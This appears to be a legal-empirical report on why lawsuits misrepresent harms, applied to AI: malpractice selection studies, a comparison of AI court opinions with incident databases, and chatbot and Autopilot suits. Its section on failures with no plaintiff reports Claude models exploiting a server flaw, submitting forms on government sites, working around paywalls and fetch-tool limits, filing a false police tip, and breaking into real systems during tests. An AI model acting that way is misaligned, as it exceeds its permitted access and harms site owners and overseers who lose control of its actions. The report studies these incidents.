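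Malpractice claims that involved no medical error went to trial 23% of the time, compared with 10% for claims that involved one. At those rates, claims without an error made up about 57% of trials, though they were 37% of all claims. Plaintiffs won 21% of verdicts, while insurers paid something in 61% of the claims that ended out of court. Someone who studied only verdicts could easily conclude that most malpractice claims are baseless.

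This is strong evidence that settlement changes the mix of cases in the direction several of the models predict. Klerman and Lee point out that this could happen because doctors have reputations to protect or because they know more than their patients about what went wrong. The study cannot separate the two explanations. The reviewers also knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced some of their judgments even though the researchers told them to ignore it.

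Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, found that the strongest predictor of a valid claim going unpaid was that it had ended in a trial verdict. They take this as a sign that patients harmed by error do badly in front of juries. Selection could also produce this result. If insurers settle the claims where error is easiest to prove, juries will mostly see those where it is hardest, and will reject many of them without being biased.

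A much older set of cases allows a more direct test, because juries gave verdicts even after the two sides had settled. In thirteenth-century England, victims prosecuted many crimes themselves and could drop the case in return for money. From 1239, judges sent many of these settled cases to a jury anyway. The jurors were local men who were supposed to know the facts already, so they did not need the victim's help. In a 1247 case, John son of Benedict had accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him. They settled, but the jurors told the judges that Ivo had hit John with a hatchet, planted stolen goods on him and handed him to the sheriff. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

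Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* examines 240 cases from 1239 to 1263 with enough information to compare. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of the settled cases and in 37% of the cases that the victim took to trial. (Klerman and Lee's later review reverses these two figures.) When the victim dropped the case without settling, 74% of defendants were innocent. Settlement therefore removed mostly guilty defendants and abandonment removed mostly innocent ones, which left a mixed group for trial.

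The gap is large, but more than half of the settled cases have no surviving verdict, and jurors may have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman finds that the gap remains under the most plausible assumptions about the missing verdicts. It also fits the asymmetric stakes hypothesis, since a convicted defendant usually paid a large fine to the king and the victim received none of it.

Few studies have this kind of data on settled cases. Most tests of the models use the share of trials that plaintiffs win. According to Klerman and Lee, Waldfogel (1995) found that plaintiffs won close to half of trials where few cases, for example about 10%, went to trial. Where trials were common, the win rate was often far from half. Priest and Klein's model predicts this pattern.

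Waldfogel used American data, and Priest and Klein had American courts in mind. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, looked for the same pattern in about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts. Fewer than 25% of cases settle there, far below the American rate. Fewer litigants have lawyers, and the parties have no broad right to demand each other's documents. The results nonetheless supported the prediction that win rates approach 50% as trials become rarer, rather than the rival prediction that one side's better information would push the rate away from 50%. Chang and Hubbard call the evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

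In the malpractice files, only 15% of claims ended in a verdict, yet plaintiffs won far fewer than half of those verdicts. This is compatible with the Taiwan result, because the 50% prediction assumes that both sides have equal stakes, and a doctor also has a reputation to lose. An AI developer facing an injury suit is more like a doctor or a hospital than the average party to a civil dispute in Taiwan, so malpractice is probably the better guide to which AI cases will reach trial.

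### Similar payouts in New York

The main evidence against selection comes from New York City, where lawyers who work for a share of the damages must file a statement with the court whenever a case ends. They must do this even if the client received nothing or never sued. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, got permission to study the confidential statements filed in Manhattan and the Bronx from 2004 to 2013. Of 292,689 cases, 84% settled, clients abandoned 13%, and courts decided 1.3%. (The outcome of the rest is unknown.)

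*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* reports an average settlement of $89,168 and an average court award of $92,534, counting the 71% of decided cases that plaintiffs lost as awards of zero. If defendants had settled their weakest cases and fought their strongest, the average settlement should have been clearly larger than the average award. The spread of amounts was similar too, which suggests there may have been little selection in these cases.

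This finding deserves weight because the sample is huge and includes settlement amounts, which researchers almost never see. The match is looser than the averages suggest, though. Awards vary so much that their average has a margin of error of about $20,000. The two distributions look alike only if we assume that plaintiffs were equally likely to win small and large cases, and even then formal tests find a difference, mainly because settlements cluster at round numbers such as $25,000. The comparison also leaves out abandoned cases, which were probably weaker than the rest.

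Similar amounts also do not show that the cases were similar, because a settlement reflects both the size of the injury and the chance of winning. One patient might settle for $90,000 with a 90% chance of winning $100,000 for a broken wrist, and another might settle for the same sum with a 9% chance of winning $1 million for brain damage. If every case like the first settled and courts heard only cases like the second, the average amounts would still match. The malpractice and medieval studies measured the strength of each case directly and found large differences.

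The amounts also can't show whether some kinds of accident are missing altogether. The statements cover only people who hired a lawyer, so people like the older patients in Colorado who never made a claim would not appear in them. Helland and colleagues found more claims per resident in poor areas, such as Harlem and the Bronx, than in rich ones. This may be compatible with the finding that poorer patients are less likely to claim, since poorer residents may have more accidents, or a payment of a few thousand dollars may matter more to them. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of injuries.

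The same data show how much a settlement rate depends on whether it includes abandoned cases. In New York, the rate is 84% of all cases but 98.5% if one excludes the abandoned ones. Helland and colleagues suggest that the common belief that 95% of cases settle may come from a misreading of H. Laurence Ross's well-known study of car-insurance claims. Only 4% of those claims went to trial, but another 32% ended with neither a trial nor a payment, so only 64% settled.

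Almost half of the New York cases ended before anyone filed a lawsuit, so a search of court records would have missed them. Judges decided at most 2.4% of the filed cases, whereas in two federal districts that Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers studied, judges ended about 13% of cases on motions alone. If AI suits follow the same pattern, those in federal court will be more likely to produce a written decision, whatever harm they concern.

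### When lawsuits run ahead of the evidence

Lawsuits can misrepresent harm in other ways besides missing claims. In the early 1990s, many thousands of American women claimed that silicone breast implants gave them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus. The Food and Drug Administration restricted the implants in 1992, after manufacturers failed to show that the implants were safe. In 1994 several manufacturers agreed to a settlement worth about $4 billion, and the next year Dow Corning, the leading maker, filed for bankruptcy.

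Most of the large studies comparing women with and without implants appeared only after the lawsuits had begun. They generally found that women with implants had no higher rate of these diseases. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that implants caused the diseases. It did find that ruptures, infections and painful hardening around the implant were common. The product therefore had real defects, but the most expensive claims were about a harm it probably did not cause.

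Coincidence explains how so many sincere claims could be wrong. If a million people use a product and 1% of them later develop some disease for unrelated reasons, 10,000 people can truthfully say they got sick after they started using it. Once the first large verdict makes the news, many of them will suspect a connection, and lawyers will look for more of them. Only a comparison with people who did not use the product can show whether 10,000 cases is more than one would expect.

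The same mistake is easy to make with popular AI products. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, many will have a mental-health crisis while they are using it, whether or not it contributed. A growing number of lawsuits would not by itself show that the chatbot was making people ill. In an individual case, however, the evidence may be better than it was for implants, because a conversation log can show that the chatbot encouraged someone to do something dangerous. No comparable record showed what an implant had done to a woman's immune system.

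### What carries over to AI

Most medical malpractice harms never reach court because no one makes a claim. In Utah and Colorado, about 97% of negligent injuries never led to one. Settlement had a smaller effect, making claims that involved an error a little less than half as likely to reach trial as claims that did not. If AI harms are similar, researchers will learn more by finding harmed people who never make a claim than by studying why lawsuits settle.

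The 97% figure may not carry over to AI. A hospital patient at least knows which hospital treated them, whereas someone rejected for a job by an AI system may not know a computer was involved. Purely financial losses, which negligence law mostly excludes, will also produce few claims. But a death after months of recorded conversations with a chatbot may be much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an ordinary medical error. The rate at which harms lead to claims probably differs widely between kinds of AI harm, which would skew the sample of cases that courts see.

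Measuring those rates would be harder for AI than it was in hospitals. The malpractice researchers could draw a random sample of patients, see both the treatment and at least some of its effects in the same file, and check names against insurers' records. An AI company's logs show what the system wrote but usually not what the user did next. Some victims, such as people defrauded by someone using the system, never used it themselves and so have no logs under their own names.

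Reviewers would also need a standard to apply. Doctors can compare a colleague's treatment with what their profession expects, but even they often disagree. When two doctors independently reviewed the same malpractice file, Studdert and colleagues found good agreement about surgical errors (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. A chatbot's failure to recognize a medical emergency or a suicidal user closely resembles a missed diagnosis, and no profession has yet settled what a competent chatbot should notice. Researchers comparing AI lawsuits with AI harms therefore have to rely mostly on databases of reported incidents, which also leave out harms that nobody noticed.

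## AI court opinions compared with recorded AI failures

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Volunteers and editors have collected reports for it since 2020, whether or not anyone sued, so it gives a rough picture of the failures that courts could have seen. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) compares the database with twenty years of American federal court opinions. Yu and Hutson conclude that what appears in the opinions depends less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing law lets people sue over. They are probably right about the law, but the percentages they report are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear.

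### Counting opinions and incidents

Yu and Hutson searched GovInfo, the federal government's archive of official documents, for court opinions that used "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their first ten pages. By the last search, on April 25, 2026, they had found 727, the earliest from 2006. One author read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559.

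To sort the opinions by topic, the researchers started with law professor Ryan Calo's 2017 list of AI policy problems and revised it over five rounds, reading ten opinions in each. They found no litigation about certifying AI systems as safe and very little about people losing jobs to AI, both of which were on Calo's list. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then applied the finished list to the remaining opinions. Two people checked a random 50 of those, and agreement on topics was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

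Yu and Hutson took the incidents from a copy of the database dated March 16, 2026. Its entries already had labels from the AI Risk Repository, a classification developed at MIT. One person matched these labels to the court topics by comparing their descriptions. The published shares imply a total of about 988 incidents. The table shows the categories that Yu and Hutson discuss.

| Kind of incident | Incidents | Share of incidents | Nearest court topic | Opinions | Share of opinions |
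|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System safety failures and limitations | 261 | 26.42% | None clear | | |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 19.53% | Split across several | | |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 147 | 14.88% | Justice and equity | 22 | 4.69% |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 84 | 8.50% | None clear | | |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 7.69% | Data protection | 43 | 9.17% |
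| Devaluation of human effort | 2 | 0.20% | Intellectual property | 135 | 28.79% |

Intellectual property is the most common topic in the court opinions but is almost absent from the recorded incidents. Discrimination's share of the incidents is three times its share of the opinions. More than a quarter of the incidents are failures of the AI system itself, such as unreliable performance, and no court topic clearly corresponds to them.

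### How much of the gap is real

Most of the intellectual property opinions do not concern an AI failure. In 57 of the 135, one owner of AI technology was suing another, often over a patent or a trademark. Only 29 arose from suits by people or companies affected by an AI system, such as the music publishers who sued Anthropic for training its model on their lyrics. Many of the consumer protection opinions are about exaggerated claims about AI. In one, the Federal Trade Commission sued a business that had falsely said it used AI to find profitable products to sell online. These cases belong in a survey of AI litigation, but including them lowers every other topic's share of the total.

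Yu and Hutson calculated their topic percentages from 469 opinions, not 559, and about 27% of the 469 concern AI used in the legal process itself. Excluding topics that are not AI failures raises the share of opinions about discrimination.

| Opinions counted | Number | Share about discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| All in the published percentages | 469 | 4.7% |
| Without AI in legal proceedings | 342 | 6.4% |
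| Also without intellectual property | 207 | 10.6% |
| Also without consumer protection and competition | 103 | 21.4% |

In the last row, discrimination makes up a larger share of opinions than of incidents. That row excludes too many cases, because some consumer cases involve a real malfunction. On the incident side, removing the two kinds of incident that have no clear court topic would bring discrimination to about 23% of incidents. The threefold gap therefore results mostly from which other cases and incidents are included in the totals.

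Counting opinions per incident avoids this problem. There are about 15 discrimination opinions for every 100 discrimination incidents, and about 57 data protection opinions for every 100 privacy and security incidents. The categories used for opinions and incidents do not match exactly, but that alone probably does not explain a nearly fourfold difference. The most likely cause is an Illinois statute that lets people sue a company for collecting their fingerprints or face geometry without consent. It sets damages of at least $1,000 for a violation, so they need not prove any financial loss. Biometric systems such as facial recognition appear in 25 of the opinions, and 23 of those concern privacy.

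The court topics have no counterpart to system failures partly because they describe the legal claim, while the incident labels describe what went wrong. In *Mansfield v. Norfolk Southern*, the plaintiffs alleged that a railway had negligently relied on automated track monitoring instead of physical precautions such as fencing. Yu and Hutson classify the case as "harmful conduct", their topic for negligence and similar claims, but an incident editor could reasonably call the same event a system failure. Even if all 38 harmful conduct opinions concerned system failures, there would be only about 15 opinions for every 100 such incidents, roughly the same as for discrimination.

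Those 38 opinions matter most for judge-made safety standards, but some have little to do with safety. One concerns a company's claim that another firm used its AI service without paying. In 136 of the 342 opinions about AI outside legal proceedings, the judge never specified the kind of AI involved. A developer would learn little about how AI systems fail from reading all of these opinions.

### Two selected samples

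Opinions per incident would measure the chance of litigation only if the database recorded every kind of failure equally well. Suppose N failures of some kind occur, a fraction c of them lead to an opinion, and a fraction r reach the database. The number of opinions per incident is then

(N × c) / (N × r) = c / r

The true number of failures cancels out of the ratio of court opinions to recorded failures. A high ratio can mean that victims often sue, or that the database misses most cases. The database could easily record only a small share of privacy violations, because people seldom notice that a company has scanned their face.

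The database's editors work largely from news stories, so the failures it records depend on what journalists cover. A fake video of a celebrity can make the news within hours, while a formula that slightly underpays thousands of benefit claimants may go unnoticed for years. A tool that works badly in one hospital may never interest a reporter. Failures are also more likely to be included if the stories about them are in English or involve famous companies. The yearly count can rise because there are more failures or because interest in AI has grown.

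Some incidents probably entered the database because a lawsuit made the news. This makes the two samples more alike than they would be if editors had found the incidents independently of lawsuits, so comparing them understates the difference between litigated and unlitigated harm.

A sample of federal court opinions is bound to contain too many intellectual property cases and too few injury cases, because federal courts have exclusive authority over copyright and patent claims while state courts hear most injury suits. *Law as a Lamppost* (Freilich, 2025) describes this as a general problem. Federal court records are easier to get than state ones, so the cases researchers count depend on jurisdictional rules written for quite different reasons. Freilich also gives an example of the harm that gaps in data can cause. Officials use workers' compensation data to decide where to spend money on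 workplace safety, which directs money away from independent contractors, whose injuries nobody records systematically.

The search terms also leave out cases, because a judge may write a whole opinion about "Autopilot" or "the algorithm" without using the words "artificial intelligence". Yu and Hutson acknowledge that they may have missed opinions that use other terms. The search probably misses a disproportionate number of injury cases, where the dispute is about a named product, and keeps cases where a company has advertised its product as AI.

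### What other trackers show

The opinions about AI in legal proceedings are unusual because judges witness the failures themselves. In a typical case, somebody files a document that a chatbot wrote, and the judge or the other side notices a problem. If the same chatbot invents a source in a business report, perhaps nobody checks. Yu and Hutson count 127 opinions in this group in their percentages but 217 in their text, though their counts for the other topics agree.

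The legal profession is also the most common topic in AI on Trial, a separate collection of 500 court and administrative decisions from 39 countries and jurisdictions. Assunção (2025), who describes the collection in *Beyond Regulation*, classified the decisions by hand. Of these, 92 involve the legal profession, with the yearly count rising from three in 2021 to 32 in 2024. In one Brazilian case, a lawyer filed a petition with 43 precedents that an AI model had made up. Judges who encounter AI mostly through such cases may come to think of fabrication as its typical failure.

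Intellectual property is the second-largest category in AI on Trial, with 56 cases, or only 11% of the total. The use of AI by public authorities, for example to help process visa applications, is third with 49. Governments were defendants in only 7% of the American opinions outside legal proceedings. In many countries, people can ask a court to cancel an official decision without proving damages, which may be why these cases are more common outside the United States. If so, differences in what the law allows produce different sets of AI cases even when the technology is much the same.

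Medicine allows a closer comparison, because the lawsuits and the reported harms concern the same field. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) draws on 12 entries from two American litigation trackers and 19 reported harms from AIAAIC, another incident database. The 12 entries cover ten suits, because two suits appear in both trackers. Eleven of the entries concern insurers or state governments that used an AI tool to refuse or cut care. None of the 12 is a claim against a doctor who had relied on AI.

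The reported harms were more varied than those in the lawsuits, and four involved diagnosis, which none of the lawsuits did. Mansi and Riedl found that developers or hospitals had withdrawn most of the poorly performing tools meant for doctors after users complained. Patients who lost their insurance cover had no such influence over the insurer's software, so they had to sue. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest a less worrying reason for some of the missing cases, which is that failures that annoy paying customers may get fixed without a lawsuit. Lawsuits would then concentrate on failures that injure people who are not the customer.

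### Legal filters

Some AI harms give nobody a legal claim. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The League of Women Voters sued, arguing, among other things, that the calls broke a federal statute on telephone marketing and robocalls. That statute would not have applied if the same recording had spread on social media, though the effect on voters could have been as bad. Federal courts also require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, which rules out suits over a risk that has not yet harmed anyone.

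The economic loss rule, which bars most negligence claims for purely financial losses, removes many more failures. Suppose an AI purchasing agent wrongly cancels a shop's orders. The shop's claim against the software company will usually depend on their contract, which may cap damages at the price of the subscription. The supplier who lost the orders has no contract with the software company and probably no claim against it. If the agent had instead started a fire in the supplier's warehouse, the rule would not bar a claim for the damage.

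Causation is hard to prove when an AI system makes a bad outcome more likely but isn't its only possible cause. Suppose an unbiased process would reject 300 of 1,000 older job applicants, and a hiring tool rejects those 300 and another 100. Nobody can tell which 100 would have advanced without the bias. Each of the 400 can show only a 25% chance that bias caused their rejection, but a civil court normally requires more than 50%.

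Yu and Hutson suggest that discrimination opinions are rare partly because plaintiffs often have to prove intent to discriminate. This is true of constitutional claims against the government, but employment law also lets applicants challenge a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the main employment discrimination statute in 1971, and in 2024 a federal judge let one proceed against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers. An applicant still has to learn that such software was used and find figures on how it treated other applicants.

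Those figures, along with the logs and the model itself, usually belong to the defendant or its supplier. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) call the result a "Catch-22" in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, because a company can refuse to hand over internal evidence until the plaintiff shows why it is necessary, but the plaintiff needs that evidence to show why. In the suit over UnitedHealth's refusals to pay for elderly patients' care, for example, the two sides disputed an AI tool's role in the decisions. A developer may also have replaced the model by the time anyone asks to examine it.

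The clearest numbers come from TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which people sought its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. Source code can reveal important problems that documentation omits. An examination of FST, a similar program, found that it left out some of the DNA data, which its documentation did not disclose and which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The TrueAllele proceedings were mostly criminal, however, and civil plaintiffs in America generally have broader rights to documents, so courts may refuse disclosure less often in injury suits.

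Cen and colleagues also report that cases often settled when court-ordered disclosure exposed clear flaws, as the models of informed defendants predict.

Arbitration clauses keep many users' claims out of court. Someone who signs up for a budgeting app with an AI adviser may agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent and usually stays out of the public record. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot has made no such agreement and can go to court. Court cases are therefore likely to overrepresent injuries to bystanders relative to injuries to customers.

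Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of terrorist attacks and their families argued that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had helped spread a terrorist group's material. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never considered whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks. This defence fits less well when a company's own model generates the text, since no outside user wrote it.

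The First Amendment's protection of free speech can have a similar effect. In *Divino Group v. Google*, LGBTQ+ video makers alleged that YouTube's automated moderation had wrongly marked their work as sexually explicit. A platform can respond to such a complaint by arguing that its choice of what to show is protected editorial judgment. In 2024 the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own content rules, but did not decide whether it covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

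Even a strong legal claim needs someone to pay for the lawsuit. If a customer-service bot wrongly refuses a $300 refund, a lawyer working for a third of the damages would earn $100. The Illinois biometric statute avoids this problem by setting minimum damages. Yu and Hutson note that plaintiffs often challenge how a company collected data or described its product, because the law on those points is clearer than the law on what the system did to them. Companies then learn to obtain consent and word their advertising carefully, which doesn't make the system safer.

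A class action can combine thousands of $300 claims into one suit worth bringing. Yu and Hutson counted 37 opinions in class actions. Consumer protection claims appeared in 25 of them, privacy claims in 16 and injury claims in only nine, with some suits making several kinds of claim. For most damages claims, a judge will allow a class only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them. Claims about a hiring tool that applies the same test to everyone can meet this condition, but claims about a chatbot that gives a million people different financial advice probably cannot, because the court would have to read each conversation and decide whether that user had relied on the advice. Arbitration clauses also often rule out class actions.

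These filters remove some kinds of failure much more often than others, so litigation is skewed as well as too rare. A serious physical injury to a bystander passes most of the filters, while a small financial loss to the user of a personalized app could fail five or six of them, even if many other users had the same loss.

### Failures with no plaintiff

Some failures give nobody a reason to sue. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Federal, state and local government agencies ran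 some of the websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

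The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, and neither the company nor the police had known about it before then, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

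Probably nobody could win damages for this. The tip named no suspect, so it defamed nobody. The victim's family might well be upset by it, but negligence law seldom compensates distress alone. The police lost very little time. Yet Anthropic could have added one more line to the model's instructions with almost no effort. Under the Hand formula, even a small chance of sending detectives after an invented witness could justify that precaution. A judge is unlikely to weigh the precaution against the risk, because the loss this time was close to zero.

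Lawsuits over the other behaviours would face similar obstacles. The operator of a website that charges for data could sue for the unpaid fee, but the fee may be too small to justify a lawyer. The main federal anti-hacking statute lets the owner of a computer sue, but usually only after losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Using link shorteners harmed nobody in particular. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An organization that wants to keep a security flaw quiet has a good reason not to describe it in a public complaint.

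The government could respond without a lawsuit. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

Some of Anthropic's earlier cases come closer to an ordinary lawsuit, because a company that had to investigate a break-in could at least show what the investigation cost. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment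 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic found its four break-ins much as the malpractice researchers found unreported injuries, by searching records instead of waiting for complaints. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It had missed a group of transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic's staff found the fourth when they checked those in August. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

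This is closer to a count of the whole population than court opinions or news reports can provide, but the transcripts came from the company's own testing and training, not from customers' everyday use. Claude was also checking the behaviour of other Claude models, and might overlook the same things they did. Without mandatory incident reporting, the results also depend on which companies choose to look for failures and publish them. A developer that searches its logs and discloses what it finds can appear less safe than one that never searches, because only the first adds entries to the incident database.

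## What the chatbot, social media and driver-assistance suits have changed

Serious physical injuries are among the harms most likely to get past the legal filters, and nearly all of the best-known AI injury suits are about deaths, suicide attempts or severe mental illness. Juries have decided cases about cars and social media. The chatbot suits have so far produced a few early rulings, some settlements and many unproven allegations, but the companies have already changed their products considerably.

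### Garcia and the first chatbot ruling

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that they had designed the chatbots to seem human and to keep children talking, without adequate safeguards or warnings. Her claims included negligence and defective design.

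In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the suit. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, Conway also kept the founders in the case and found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the dangers. Because Conway was taking Garcia's allegations as true, she did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

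Commentators disagree about whether the judge held that a chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the ruling as holding that it is, while Mondaq describes the question as open. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) is more exact, describing the chatbot as a product only so far as the claims concern its design and not the ideas in its messages.

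Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and no other court has to follow it. Lawyers still cite it often because little other legal authority on chatbots exists.

### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT began as his homework assistant, became his confidant and gave him information about suicide methods. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, but used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material and not conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it will help them under the Hand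 formula, because a precaution a company already has should be cheap to extend.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in its reply to the suit that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

California allows one judge to manage similar suits from different counties. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Most plaintiffs claim negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The cases have not gone to trial, so nobody has yet proved in court that ChatGPT caused any of the alleged injuries. Murphy designated a California appeals court to review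 the proceeding. Unlike Conway's ruling, a published opinion from that court would bind trial courts throughout the state.

The plaintiffs' petition for coordination describes the first eight suits in detail. Five concern people who died, aged from 16 to 48. The other three were brought by people aged 30, 32 and 48 who survived and say ChatGPT made them delusional. All eight concern the same model, GPT-4o, and injuries in or after April 2025. The courts are therefore examining in detail one version of one product over a few months, though their rules will mostly govern later models.

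### Medical advice and injuries to other people

Some newer suits concern bad medical advice. Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose in May 2025. His parents allege that GPT-4o gave him personalized advice on combining drugs, according to PPC Land (2026). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT mixed inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In the most recent of the three suits, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

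These are all allegations in suits filed between May and October 2026, but the suits widen the range of failures before the courts, since wrong advice about a drug can kill someone who has no emotional attachment to a chatbot. The epilepsy suit accuses ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepts the comparison with a doctor, it could apply the standard of care for doctors, which would be a clearer test than any available for a chatbot that acts as a friend.

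Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself, according to Fortune (2025). The son's estate has also sued, and in April 2026 a federal judge let its case continue alongside the one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Seven more suits arose from one school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A count of suits can therefore overstate the number of separate failures.

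The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). Negligence law does not usually require anyone to prevent a stranger's crime, so what OpenAI knew matters. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that has flagged a user's account will find it harder to argue that it could not have known. This also gives companies an incentive not to look for dangerous users, because they will then have fewer records of having ignored them.

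### Florida and the other states

An attorney general can sue without an injured client. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, bringing ten consumer-protection claims and seeking to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September he asked the court for a temporary order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails.

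*Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that his request also cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into outside servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge. These resemble the incidents at Anthropic that gave private individuals little reason to sue.

Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also raise poor tax advice, damage to users' critical thinking and "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These suits cover a much broader set of failures than the private ones, so public enforcement could correct some of the skew.

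The correction may be smaller than the number of suits suggests. The eight states use the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so their attorneys general did not independently decide which failures matter most. The main legal theory also concerns what OpenAI told the public. A company could reduce that liability by promising less, without making its models safer.

### What juries have decided

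The driver-assistance case *Benavides v. Tesla* began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

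Her family and Angulo argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it on unsuitable roads and it did too little to keep them attentive. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn of its limits. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to McGee, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, and an appeal could produce a precedent.

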